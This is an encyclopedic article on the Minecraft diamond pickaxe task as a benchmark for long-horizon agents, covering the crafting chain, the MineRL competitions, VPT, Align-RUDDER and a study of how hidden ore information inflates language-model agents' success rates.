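# The Minecraft diamond pickaxe task as a measure of long-horizon success in open-world agents

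## The game, the task and the chain of items

The diamond pickaxe task is a test for artificial agents in the video game Minecraft. An agent starts empty-handed in a newly generated world and has a fixed amount of game time to make a pickaxe with a diamond head. It needs an iron pickaxe to mine the diamonds, a furnace to smelt the iron, stone to build the furnace, a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone, and wood from a tree to make the wooden pickaxe. Researchers use the task to see whether an agent can pursue a distant goal through thousands of small actions, many of which can spoil later ones.

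Minecraft, which the Swedish studio Mojang released in full in 2011, has no story. Its world is made of cubes, each of a single material such as dirt, sand, wood, stone or ore. Players break these blocks, pick up what falls out and place blocks wherever they like. The items they collect go into an inventory, which is a grid of slots. Nine of those slots run along the bottom of the screen so that players can switch quickly between tools.

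### Survival mode

The task takes place in survival mode, where players begin with nothing and must gather or make everything they use. In creative mode, the main alternative, they have unlimited blocks. Rows of hearts and chicken drumsticks on the screen show the player's health and hunger. Long falls, deep water, lava and monsters reduce health. Monsters appear in the dark, at night on the surface and at any hour in unlit caves. A full day and night last 20 minutes, so a player who starts at dawn has about ten minutes before evening.

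A player who dies comes back to life near the starting point in the same world, but drops everything they were carrying at the place where they died. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI study that produced the first agent able to make a diamond pickaxe, kept this rule and let the attempt continue after a death. The agent could in principle start over, but with half the time gone and an empty inventory, it would usually have little chance of succeeding.

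The game builds each world from a random number, so an agent cannot memorize a route. One attempt may begin in a forest and the next in a desert with no tree in sight. Each ore, however, lies at roughly the same depth in every world. According to Minecraft Maps, a website for players, worlds in version 1.17.1 and earlier run from level 0 at the bottom to level 255 at the top, with coal below level 128, iron below level 64 (about sea level) and diamonds only in levels 1 to 15. Version 1.18 extended the world downwards and moved the ores, but agent researchers have often stayed with older versions. *Optimus-1* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses version 1.16.5. To reach diamonds in that version, an agent must dig almost to the bottom of the world, where lava and monsters are common.

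### From a tree to a diamond

Players craft items by arranging materials in the right pattern on a small grid. The inventory screen has a two-by-two grid, which is enough for the first few recipes. The player hits a tree trunk with a bare hand for about three seconds to collect a log, then turns each log into four planks. Two planks make four sticks, and four planks make a crafting table, a block that the player places in the world and opens to get a three-by-three grid.

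An agent needs a crafting table within reach to make any pickaxe in the chain. According to the player-written Minecraft Wiki, each one takes two sticks for the handle and three units of one material for the head. The head fills a row of three squares, so the pattern does not fit in the inventory grid.

The player makes a wooden pickaxe from three planks and two sticks, because stone drops cobblestone only when broken with a pickaxe. Three cobblestones make the head of a stone pickaxe, the weakest pickaxe that can harvest iron ore according to Beebom's *Minecraft Ore Distribution Guide*. Eight more cobblestones make a furnace, which the player needs because raw ore can't be used for crafting. The player smelts the ore by putting it in the furnace's upper slot and fuel in the lower one, and an iron ingot comes out ten seconds later.

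Three iron ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe. Diamond ore drops a diamond when mined with an iron pickaxe but not with a stone one, so an agent that mines the ore before it has an iron pickaxe destroys the block and gets nothing. An iron pickaxe lasts for 251 uses, according to the Minecraft Wiki. A long tunnel in search of diamonds can use up a good part of that, though a player can save uses by digging through plain stone with a stone pickaxe. Three diamonds and two more sticks, combined at a crafting table, make the diamond pickaxe and complete the task.

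"Chain" is a slight simplification. In *SEIHAI*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021), whose agent won a 2020 competition on an earlier version of this problem, point out that the sticks and the crafting table can be made in either order, as can the stone pickaxe and the furnace. Li and colleagues therefore store the recipes as a directed graph, with an arrow from each material to the things it helps make. They then sort the graph so that every item comes after all the items it depends on, and any such order is a workable plan.

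An agent can sometimes skip parts of the chain. According to the Minecraft Wiki, 41.2% of village toolsmiths' chests and 7% of abandoned mineshaft chests contain an iron pickaxe. A toolsmith villager with enough trading experience also sells diamond pickaxes for 18 to 35 emeralds. An agent that finds a village can therefore skip the furnace and the iron, but it cannot count on one being nearby, and collecting the emeralds would take far longer than collecting the diamonds. Without such a find, an agent must complete every step above.

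An agent loses the most progress when it dies, but smaller losses are just as common a worry. It can throw items away by pressing the wrong key, lose them to lava, or leave its crafting table behind. Baker and colleagues describe how this last mistake happens. Right after making a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down, and a system that earns points for cobblestone soon learns to do so. The agent then has its three cobblestones at the bottom of a shaft, while the table it needs for crafting is still on the surface. It could have avoided the climb by taking a few seconds to break the table and carry it along. The agent should also take its furnace, but in Java Edition, the computer version of the game, a furnace disappears if the player breaks it without a pickaxe.

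### Counting the materials

The recipes are fixed, so the smallest possible shopping list is a matter of addition.

| Item | Planks | Sticks | Cobblestones | Iron ingots | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Stone pickaxe | – | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Furnace | – | – | 8 | – | – |
| Iron pickaxe | – | 2 | – | 3 | – |
| Diamond pickaxe | – | 2 | – | – | 3 |
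| Total | 7 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

Eight sticks take four planks, which brings the total to 11 planks. Three logs make 12 planks, according to *How to make wooden pickaxe in Minecraft* on the gaming site Sportskeeda, so three logs are enough. Each iron ore block gives one ingot, and each diamond ore block gives one diamond. The minimum is therefore 3 logs, 11 cobblestones, 3 iron ore blocks and 3 diamonds.

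The agent uses most of its wood at the start. The table, the first pickaxe and its sticks take nine planks, more than two logs can supply. Mao and colleagues ran into this when they designed a system in which one specialised agent takes over from another. If the crafting agent takes over from the tree-chopping agent as soon as the first log is collected, the whole attempt fails.

Smelting the three iron ores takes 600 steps in the furnace and needs fuel. A piece of coal smelts eight items, but an agent that has found no coal has to burn wood. According to the burn times listed by MCreator, a tool for modifying the game, a plank and a whole log each smelt one and a half items, so cutting a log into planks first gives more fuel. The old wooden pickaxe smelts one item. With three logs, the spare plank and the worn pickaxe smelt only two and a half items, not enough for the third ingot. The minimum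 is therefore three logs and a piece of coal, or four logs and no coal. Baker and colleagues saw their agent burn its wooden pickaxes as fuel once it had moved on to iron.

All this assumes a single crafting table that the agent carries along or comes back to. A new table takes four planks, or one log. An agent that builds separate tables for the wooden pickaxe, the stone pickaxe and furnace, the iron pickaxe, and the diamond pickaxe needs 23 planks, or six logs, not counting fuel. People often build several tables too. The contractors whom Baker and colleagues paid to play the game normally made an average of 5.44 an hour. A player can save planks by breaking leaves to get a few sticks, but this is slow.

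Baker and colleagues' list for their agent allows for the waste. It has the same 11 cobblestones and 3 iron ores, but 20 planks and up to 8 logs. It also includes 5 pieces of coal and 16 torches, which light the tunnels and keep monsters from appearing.

### Steps, minutes and the language of learning

Minecraft runs at 20 ticks per second, and an agent that plays at full speed makes one decision per tick. Researchers call each decision a step. One minute of play is 1,200 steps, 10 minutes is 12,000, 20 minutes is 24,000 and 60 minutes is 72,000. Breaking a log takes three seconds, or 60 steps, and the agent must hold down the same mouse button throughout.

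These are minutes of game time. According to the Minecraft Wiki, almost everything in the game is timed in ticks, not seconds, so the same events take longer on an overloaded computer. Baker and colleagues rebuilt the game so that it could run faster or slower than normal without glitches. A time limit in steps therefore gives the agent the same amount of game time on any machine, whether it takes a millisecond or half a minute to choose an action.

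An *agent* is a program that receives observations from the game and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them. The policy is now nearly always a neural network that takes in what the agent has seen so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An *episode* is one attempt, from the fresh start until the agent succeeds, runs out of time or meets another stopping rule.

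*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to imitate people, using recordings of their play. It adjusts the network to give a high probability to the action the person took at each moment. The procedure does not specifically reward getting diamonds, so if the people in the recordings mostly built houses, the trained agent will mostly try to build houses.

*Reinforcement learning* trains by trial and error. The agent plays many episodes, and after each step the environment returns a number, the *reward*, which is zero most of the time. Baker and colleagues gave 1 for a wooden pickaxe, for instance, 4 for an iron one and 8 for a diamond one. Training then pushes the policy towards actions that led to more reward. What it maximises, on average over many episodes, is the *return*:

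G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, while γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This discounting is a large part of why the task is hard to learn. Baker and colleagues set γ to 0.999, and they found that human players often need more than 10,000 actions to get from an iron pickaxe to their first diamond. Over 10,000 steps, a reward shrinks to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of its original size, which is less than a twenty-thousandth. The diamond reward therefore counts for almost nothing when the agent has just made the iron pickaxe. Rewards for intermediate items help earlier in the chain, where the gaps are shorter, but there is no item to reward between the iron pickaxe and the diamond.

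### One diamond and a diamond pickaxe

An older version of the problem, ObtainDiamond from the MineRL competitions, ends when the agent picks up a single diamond. Results on the two tasks are not interchangeable, although the tasks share every step through the iron pickaxe and the dig. The diamond pickaxe needs three diamonds, and a vein may hold only one, in which case the agent has to resume searching at the same depth, near the same lava, with a more worn tool. It also needs two sticks that the agent has not already turned into torches, and a crafting table or four planks to make one, in a place where no trees grow. An agent can get one diamond without planning for any of this, but to make the pickaxe it must set aside wood for the final steps before it leaves the forest.

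The figures of Baker and colleagues show the gap between collecting diamonds and making the pickaxe. Their best agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5%, so roughly one in eight episodes that reached diamonds ended with the tool. Human players with the same goal got diamonds in 15% of cases and the pickaxe in 12%, so four out of five who got diamonds also made the pickaxe. The agent collected diamonds slightly more often than the people did but made the pickaxe only about a fifth as often.

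## How the task became a standard test

Researchers were using Minecraft before anyone set an agent the goal of finding a diamond. Malmo, a simulator published in 2016, let programs play the game, and researchers studied navigation, combat, block placing and following instructions. Most of that work used small custom-made maps, and some agents could move only in two dimensions or one square at a time. In *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) attributed these restrictions to the difficulty of the full game, which the learning methods of the time could not handle. They wanted a test in the game as people play it.

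### What the full game offers

In a game with fixed levels, a program can score well by learning the levels. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* that entrants to earlier competitions often trained on a chosen set of worlds, which made their methods hard to reuse. Minecraft avoids this problem by generating a new world for every attempt.

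An agent acting at random is very unlikely to collect even one log. Baker and colleagues considered an agent that already faces a tree and presses the attack button at random half the time. It must attack for 60 steps in a row to collect the log, so its chance of success is one half multiplied by itself 60 times, or about one in a billion billion. Diamonds come much later in the task. In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019) estimated that iron is 20 times more common than diamonds, and they thought it practically impossible to find a diamond by random exploration.

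The game keeps a list of what the agent is carrying, so a program can check for a diamond over as many attempts as the researchers can run. It can check for the intermediate items just as easily, which lets researchers rank agents that never find a diamond and see where each one got stuck. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organisers needed people to rate the agents in BASALT, a sister competition they ran in 2021, where they conveyed the goals through human demonstrations instead of rewards.

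Minecraft is also among the best-selling games ever made. The MineRL organisers expected its popularity to attract entrants who already knew the rules, and it gave Baker and colleagues videos to train on. Their search for survival-mode videos found about 270,000 hours, of which about 70,000 remained after they removed other game modes and clips that showed logos or the player's face.

Both groups hoped that progress in the game would carry over to other problems. The MineRL organisers compared it with robotics, because the agent sees a changing three-dimensional world in first person. OpenAI called its agent a step towards programs that can use computers in general. Neither group had evidence for this yet. Baker and colleagues ran all their experiments in Minecraft, and the organisers of the 2020 competition listed its restriction to one game as a limitation.

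### MineRL: the recordings and the rules

MineRL began as a project led from Carnegie Mellon University, and its organisers thought reinforcement learning needed far too much practice. In their 2019 proposal, Guss and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2, had trained on more than 11,000 years of play. Even simple Atari games took 200 to 900 hours. Few research groups could afford to repeat such work, and a robot or a self-driving car cannot practise for centuries. The organisers wanted methods that learn from people and then need much less practice.

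The researchers collected human play on a public Minecraft server, which players found in the ordinary server lists. Players gave their consent on a web page, installed a plugin, picked a task and earned in-game money in proportion to how well they did. The plugin recorded the data passing between the player's computer and the server, so the researchers could replay a session and render it again with different textures or lighting, which a video would not have allowed. The first release contained more than 500 hours of play, or over 60 million pairs of what a player saw and what the player did next.

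Most of the recordings came from smaller tasks, such as chopping trees or walking to a target, and from free play. Mao and colleagues counted only 211 recordings of ObtainDiamond, the full search for a diamond.

The organisers then ran ObtainDiamond as a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2019, 2020 and 2021. An episode lasted at most 18,000 steps (15 minutes of play) and ended early if the agent found a diamond or died. The agent saw a small picture of the game and a list of its items. Simplified crafting actions let it make a pickaxe with one command if it had the materials and stood near a crafting table.

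Entrants could train their agents on at most 8 million steps of play, about 110 hours, which Kanervisto and colleagues put at 450 full episodes. For the final round, entrants submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it from scratch on fixed hardware. The 2019 proposal allowed four days for this, but the organisers gave each entry six. They also changed the look of the game for the final so that programs tuned to details such as the colour of tree bark would fail.

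Agents scored points the first time they obtained each item in an episode.

| Item | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

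An entry's final score was its average over 100 episodes, or 200 in 2020. The organisers made the scale so steep to favour agents that come close to a diamond over those that reliably collect easy items. This makes the averages hard to interpret. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe once in 50 episodes and collects nothing in the other 49 scores 10.9, while one that gets no further than a crafting table and a stick in every episode scores 11.

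### Three competitions

None of the 47 teams in the 2019 MineRL competition found a diamond. The winner, a team called CDS, scored 61.61, and its best episode ended just short of the goal. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) reported in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that seven of the top nine teams used the recordings of human play, and six split the task into parts and trained the agent to switch between them. The runner-up learned from the recordings alone, without practising in the game.

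All nine had also shortened the agent's list of actions, for instance by dropping those that human experts almost never used. The organisers were unhappy about this because they wanted methods that would work outside Minecraft, and the entrants were putting much of their effort into applying their knowledge of the game. The organisers had also spent more hours than they expected checking code for hand-written rules.

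For the 2020 competition, the organizers hid the meaning of the controls so that entrants could no longer write rules such as "if you have three planks and two sticks, make a pickaxe". A neural network converted the agent's actions and inventory into lists of 64 numbers that people could not interpret, and only the game's image was left unchanged. Most of the leading teams responded by using a program to sort the encoded actions of human players into about a hundred groups and having the agent choose among the groups.

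The number of teams rose to 95, but the task had become harder. The organisers' report on the year lists cit-ec.de as the winner with 72.51 points, but the organisers later disqualified the team for breaking the rules, which left Mao and colleagues in first place with 39.55. Their agent used trained policies to chop trees and dig stone. Once it had a stone pickaxe, it looked for iron by mixing digging with random actions, since the ore could be anywhere underground. Again, no team found a diamond.

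In 2021 the organisers added an easier introductory track for newcomers, where entrants could write rules by hand, design their own actions and rewards, and train for as long as they liked. The research track kept the old limits. Entrants in the introductory track obtained the competition's first diamonds.

| Year and track | Best final score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.61 | None |
| 2020 | 39.55 | None |
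| 2021, research | 76.97 | None |
| 2021, introductory | 645.55 | 21 in 100 episodes |

The team WinOrGoHome won the introductory track. It gave its agent 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and designed a more detailed set of rewards. It then trained the agent for 2.5 billion steps, more than 300 times the research track's limit. The MineRL version of the game ran at no more than 300 steps per second, so this would have taken about three months with one copy running. The team also entered the research track with a different agent, which learned only from recordings, and scored 22.97.

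Team X3, the runner-up in the introductory track, wrote rules for every stage except chopping trees, which it left to a trained policy. Its agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of episodes and found a diamond in 10%.

Looking back on the three years, Kanervisto and colleagues blamed the lack of diamonds in the research track partly on the limits and partly on events that are essential but rare. For example, an agent has to make a wooden pickaxe only once per episode, after making a crafting table, putting it down and turning towards it. A learning program sees few examples of this, and the research entries lost many of their episodes at this step. A programmer can handle it with a single if-then rule. Chopping trees requires the agent to spot a tree and walk to it, which is hard to write as a rule but easier to learn.

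The comparison between the tracks is rough because entrants in the introductory track could change everything at once. But it suggests that by 2021 an agent could obtain a diamond if its developers had enough computing power and were willing to build in knowledge of Minecraft. The organisers did not consider such solutions academically interesting and kept the research track for methods that might generalise.

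### One diamond in a thousand attempts

Outside the competition, two groups had already trained agents that found diamonds in 2020, though very rarely. One of them, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), built on the program that had won in 2019 in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*. They started from human recordings and gradually stopped using them, because people make mistakes and because smooth human mouse movements translate badly into an agent's short list of actions. By the end of training, the agent learned only from its own play.

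ForgER splits the task into subgoals taken from the recordings, such as six logs and then 24 planks. A version called ForgER++ uses a list adjusted by hand. Training had no step limit, and each agent was tested in 1,000 new worlds. ForgER++ made a stone pickaxe in 751 of them, mined iron ore in 231, smelted an ingot in 98, made an iron pickaxe in 83 and found a diamond in one. The 2019 winner, retrained without the competition's limits, made 12 iron pickaxes and found no diamonds.

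A few months later, *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) reported that its agent obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. The agent kept to the competition's limit of 8 million steps but received a reward only for the diamond, not for intermediate items. It therefore had to work out the stages in between from 117 recordings of human play, 67 of which ended with a diamond.

Patil and colleagues borrowed their method from biology, where researchers line up the sequences of related proteins to find the parts they all share. They turned the ten shortest successful recordings into sequences of events, such as a change in the inventory, and lined these up. Events that many players shared became subgoals, and the program spread the reward for the diamond over them. This gave 31 subtasks, with a separate policy for each.

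An agent must complete a chain of 31 subtasks to find a diamond. With an even chance of success at each one, it would do so in about one attempt in two billion. To reach one in a thousand, it must average about 80% success per subtask.

Patil and colleagues called their agent the first pure learning method to mine a diamond, because the designers of ForgER++ had partly defined its subgoals. They give the rate for ForgER++ as 0.0667%, or one in 1,500, and Skrynnik and colleagues ran a second test of that size. With so few diamonds, the results are weak evidence for ranking the two methods. Both also used MineRL's simplified actions, which let an agent with the right materials make an iron pickaxe with one command.

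### From the diamond to the pickaxe

Baker and colleagues published VPT in June 2022. One of them, Brandon Houghton, had helped build the MineRL dataset and run the competitions, but their test was very different from ObtainDiamond. The goal was a diamond pickaxe instead of a diamond. Reinforcement learning episodes lasted 10 minutes instead of 15, and an agent that died could continue. Agents also had to use the game's native interface, opening menus and dragging items with the mouse. VPT was trained first on videos of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. Its 2.5% success rate was the first above zero reported for the pickaxe.

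Baker and colleagues produced the first human success rate on the pickaxe to compare with an agent's. They paid contractors to attempt the same goal as the agent on the same game engine, starting from a new world with an empty inventory and with 20 minutes to finish. MineRL also had recordings of people, but they came from volunteers on a public server, and entrants used them mostly as training data.

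OpenAI released the contractors' recordings, the trained models and the game environment, which combined MineRL with a package for modifying Minecraft. It also worked with the organisers of that year's MineRL competition so contestants could start from its models. The environment was based on Minecraft 1.16, the version Li and colleagues were still using two years later.

Patil and colleagues were still using the single-diamond task, ObtainDiamond, when they presented a revised version of Align-RUDDER at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022, a month after VPT appeared. Since then, "the diamond task" has been ambiguous. It can mean collecting one diamond within 15 minutes using ready-made crafting commands, or finding three diamonds and making a pickaxe within 10 minutes using a mouse and keyboard.

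Align-RUDDER's 0.1% is its success rate for obtaining a diamond, while VPT's 2.5% is for crafting a diamond pickaxe, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A closer match to the 0.1% is VPT's rate of almost 20% for collecting a diamond, which it reached with less time per episode and harder controls. Even that comparison is loose, because VPT trained for about 14 billion frames and Align-RUDDER for 8 million steps.

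## What the agent sees, what it may do and how the world is set

Anyone who sets up the diamond pickaxe task has to decide what information the agent receives, which actions it can take and which rules the world follows. Because these choices vary, the same task name covers tests of very different difficulty. One agent may have to spot diamond ore in a small, dark picture, while another can call a function that returns the position of ore it has never seen. Align-RUDDER could make an iron pickaxe with one command, but VPT had to drag the ingots and sticks into a grid with the mouse.

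### Mouse, keyboard and a small picture

VPT played through Minecraft's native interface. Its only input was the game's 640 by 360 pixel image, which Baker and colleagues shrank to 128 by 128 to save computing power. They found this to be the smallest size at which the menus were still legible. The agent had to read its health, tools and materials from the image, and it could see its full inventory only by opening it.

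At each step, the agent chose which keys and mouse buttons to press and how to move the mouse. Baker and colleagues allowed 11 mouse movements along each axis, or 121 in all. They spaced these more closely near zero because clicking on a square in a menu takes more precision than looking around. They also excluded pointless button combinations, such as walking forwards and backwards at once, which left 8,641, counting whether or not the mouse moves. CraftJarvis' *General Information* gives the same totals for MineStudio, a later simulator that uses VPT's format.

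To make a wooden pickaxe with these controls, the agent first places a crafting table and right-clicks it to open the grid. It picks up its planks with one click, drops one in each of three squares and puts the rest back. Then it picks up the sticks, drops one in each of two squares and moves the finished pickaxe to its inventory. This takes about nine clicks, nearly all on different squares. The game's recipe book offers a shorter way, but the agent has to find the recipe with the mouse because Baker and colleagues did not let it type freely in the search bar.

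### The odds of collecting one log

In Baker and colleagues' example, an agent that faces a tree and attacks in a random half of its steps has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of making the 60 consecutive attacks needed to collect a log. If it kept trying, it would need 2⁶¹ − 2 steps on average, or about 3.7 billion years of play. The true odds are worse because the agent must also keep the mouse pointed at the same block, which the calculation ignores. When Baker and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an untrained network, it never learned to collect logs reliably.

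The odds improve quickly if each decision lasts longer, for example if the agent still attacks half the time but the game repeats each chosen action for several steps.

| Steps per decision | Decisions needed for a log | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 in 1.2 billion billion |
| 4 | 15 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 64 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020) describes the agent that came third in the 2019 MineRL competition. The team merged each run of identical actions in the human recordings into a single action labelled with the run's length, and the agent learned to predict how many steps an action should last. They also restricted camera movement on each axis, horizontal and vertical, to 30 degrees in either direction or none.

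Making blocks break faster has a similar effect. If a log breaks in one step, even a random agent facing a tree will collect it almost at once. The change also helps later in the task, because the agent can dig a longer tunnel in the same number of steps and so see more rock while it looks for diamonds.

Learning from people makes an agent more likely to break a log, without any change to the game. An agent that has learned to attack in 90% of its steps when it faces a tree breaks the log in 0.2% of tries, while one that attacks in 99% succeeds in 55% of tries. The model that Baker and colleagues trained on video collected logs before any reinforcement learning.

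### Crafting with one command

According to Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, MineRL agents saw an image of only 64 by 64 pixels and a list of their items. The agents had ready-made commands for crafting, smelting and placing blocks, but walked and looked around much as a human player does.

AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021*, a page of code from the platform that hosted the competition, lists these commands. One makes planks, sticks, torches or a crafting table anywhere. Another makes a furnace or a wooden, stone or iron tool near a crafting table, and a third smelts iron or makes charcoal near a furnace. MineDojo, another simulator built on the game, has a similar design, with a single crafting action that takes the desired item as an argument, according to MineDojo's *Action Space*.

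With a crafting command, the agent does not have to open a menu, aim the cursor or know the pattern. The MineRL command for tools has eight settings, one of which does nothing. An agent that stands at a crafting table with planks and sticks and picks a setting at random at each step will make a wooden pickaxe within eight steps on average, unless it first uses up its planks on an axe. With a mouse, a random agent would have to make nine clicks, each in the right place.

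The inventory list also helps, because it determines which commands will work. Scheller and colleagues trained one agent by imitation alone, then added a separate inventory input to the part that chose crafting and smelting commands. Its average score rose from 10.3 to 16.2. The size of the gain is uncertain because scores varied by four or five points between training runs and each version had only three runs.

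Agents that run in the same simulator can use different interfaces. MineRL's version 1.0 removed the crafting and smelting commands and the list of items, according to its notes on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. An older edition of MineRL's *General Information* describes a 64 by 64 picture, while the newer edition describes a 640 by 360 picture and nothing else for most tasks. Li and colleagues put the two commands back for Optimus-1, which moves, mines and looks around with a mouse and keyboard at 20 steps a second but crafts and smelts with single commands.

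### Programs that find the ore

Many language-model agents write short programs instead of pressing keys. The programs call a library such as Mineflayer, which controls a Minecraft character and returns nearby blocks, creatures and positions as data that a program can turn into text. A team of Gemini 4 agents that beat the game in 2026 also used Mineflayer.

Given an instruction to mine diamond ore, the program searches the blocks that the game's server has sent to the player's computer, picks a matching one, finds a path to it, walks or digs there and breaks it. The server sends the world in columns called chunks, which include solid rock far underground, and the search does not check whether the character could see the block, so the agent uses privileged information. The agent never has to recognise ore, choose a direction to dig or hold down a button, but it still has to plan the order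 of its steps and stay alive.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the released code of several such agents, without running it, to see how their tools choose a target. Voyager, Odyssey and ADAM search up to 32 blocks away, and MineLand up to 48. MP5 uses a map of the surrounding blocks that MineDojo copies directly from the world, but the map reaches only five blocks in each direction. MineDojo's *Observation Space* lists this map among the standard observations, along with the picture and the inventory.

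Some designers restrict what the language model itself can read. MP5's model, for example, gets information about its surroundings from answers to questions about the current picture. MP5's tools still read the map, so the agent can act on facts that the model never received.

### EviCraft: the same agent with and without hidden ore

Yi and colleagues measured how much this information helps. They built their own tools for Minecraft 1.21.1 so they could change the information available to the tools while keeping the worlds, models and commands the same. A language model writes programs that call commands such as "collect this type of block" or "tunnel until you find one". The game's clock runs only while a command is running or the character is dead, so a slow model loses no game time.

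In condition G ("perception-grounded"), the agent and its tools have information only about blocks and creatures the character has seen or touched. Every tick, the software sends rays from the character's eyes in all directions and records the first surface each ray hits within 64 blocks. It deletes a block's record if the character has not seen the block again for 400 ticks (20 seconds).

Under L ("loaded-state"), the agent and its tools can read every block and creature in the chunks the server has sent. These chunks extend at least 64 blocks to each side and span the full height of the world, so they include ore buried in rock. A Mineflayer program has the same access.

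Even G gives the agent more information than a screen would. The character sees behind itself and in the dark, and each record contains the exact type of block. When Yi and colleagues narrowed its sight to a 110-degree cone, the share of one model's runs that reached a diamond fell from 32% to 10%.

Six models started each run with an empty inventory and played for 72,000 ticks, or one hour of game time. Each model played five times in each of ten worlds under both conditions. Yi and colleagues tracked 22 milestones, from the first log to an open End portal, which leads to the game's final area. The diamond pickaxe is the twelfth milestone, so their counts also serve as results for the diamond pickaxe task with a one-hour limit.

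| Model | Pickaxes in 50 runs under G | Pickaxes in 50 runs under L |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 22 | 49 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 14 | 43 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 14 | 45 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | 28 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0 | 0 |

Kimi was the strongest of the six models, yet it made the pickaxe less often under G than the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B did under L. The counts are approximate, partly because they include runs that reached a later milestone without making the pickaxe, which an agent can do by finding items in a chest. The instructions also told the agents to head for the End portal and did not mention the pickaxe, so an agent with three diamonds was not directly told to make one.

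Yi and colleagues divided the game into 11 stages to find out where the agents lost time, and gave a new agent the supplies for each stage. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash made 30 attempts at every stage under each condition, always in the same world. The first six stages cover the diamond pickaxe task.

| Goal of the stage | Supplies at the start | Limit (ticks) | Successes under G | Successes under L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
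| 3 logs | None | 2,400 | 30 | 30 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 logs | 2,400 | 30 | 30 |
| 11 cobblestones | Wooden pickaxe | 3,600 | 30 | 30 |
| Furnace and stone pickaxe | 11 cobblestones, crafting table, 2 sticks | 2,400 | 30 | 30 |
| Iron pickaxe | Stone pickaxe, mining kit | 12,000 | 15 | 30 |
| Diamond pickaxe | Iron pickaxe, mining kit | 18,000 | 11 | 30 |

The agent never failed when it could see the materials it needed. Knowing the ore's location helped only once the agent had to search underground.

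The agent starts the diamond pickaxe stage in a cave with an iron pickaxe, 8 oak logs, a crafting table, a furnace, 8 pieces of coal, 32 cobblestones, 32 torches, 16 pieces of cooked beef and 128 blocks of dirt. It has to find three diamonds within 15 minutes and combine them with two sticks. The attempt ends if the agent dies.

Yi and colleagues ran the same stage with a second model, GLM 5.3 Flash. Under G, it made the pickaxe in 9 of 30 attempts, died in 1 and ran out of time while still alive in 20. Under L, it made the pickaxe in 28 of 30 attempts, died in 1 and ran out of time in 1.

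They also report an average score, where 130 means the agent made no progress, 150 means it found a diamond and 170 means it made the pickaxe. DeepSeek's average of 148.7 under G implies that 6 of its 19 failed attempts found at least one diamond. GLM's average of 143.3 implies that 2 of its 21 failed attempts did.

The search under G was possible in the time allowed. Thirty volunteers, each with one attempt and no practice, played this stage using the agent's commands and a three-dimensional drawing of what G records. Of these, 22 made the pickaxe and 8 ran out of time. DeepSeek made it 11 times under G and 30 times under L.

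The hidden information shortened the agents' routes. In the typical attempt, DeepSeek travelled 163 blocks under G and 66 under L. In one pair of attempts, it travelled about 466 blocks under G without obtaining a diamond, while under L it mined three ore sites and finished the pickaxe in 1,286 ticks, just over a minute.

G and L also differ in how far the agent's knowledge reaches and how long it lasts, so Yi and colleagues tested these separately. When they let G's rays pass through rock and changed nothing else, DeepSeek reached a diamond in 86% of full runs, compared with 32% under G and 90% under L. When they gave the language model only what G allows but let its tools read everything L allows, DeepSeek reached a diamond in 80% of runs and GLM in 88%. DeepSeek called its tunnelling command 851 times, and 737 of those calls returned a target's position before breaking any blocks.

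Yi and colleagues did not run Voyager or the other published agents, whose tools cannot work without the server's data, so their results do not show how often Voyager would succeed without hidden information. The results still show that a high success rate with such tools is weak evidence that an agent can search. The stage results come from one world and two models, but the gap in the full game appeared in all ten worlds for every model except the weakest.

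### Settings of the world

Researchers can also make the task easier by making diamonds more common. According to Li and colleagues, diamonds have a 0.0846% chance of appearing in Minecraft 1.16.5. They raised this to 20% at levels 2 to 16, both for Optimus-1 and for the human volunteers they compared it with. If these percentages are taken literally, a miner digging blindly would need to break about 3,500 blocks to get three diamonds at the normal rate and 15 at the raised one.

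The results do not fit such an extreme change. The volunteers completed 86% of the tasks that needed iron but only 17% of those that needed diamonds, even though they had three times as many steps for the diamond tasks. The change may therefore have worked differently from what the percentage suggests. Either way, Optimus-1's 15.71% success rate for the diamond pickaxe (11 of 70 attempts) comes from a world with extra diamonds.

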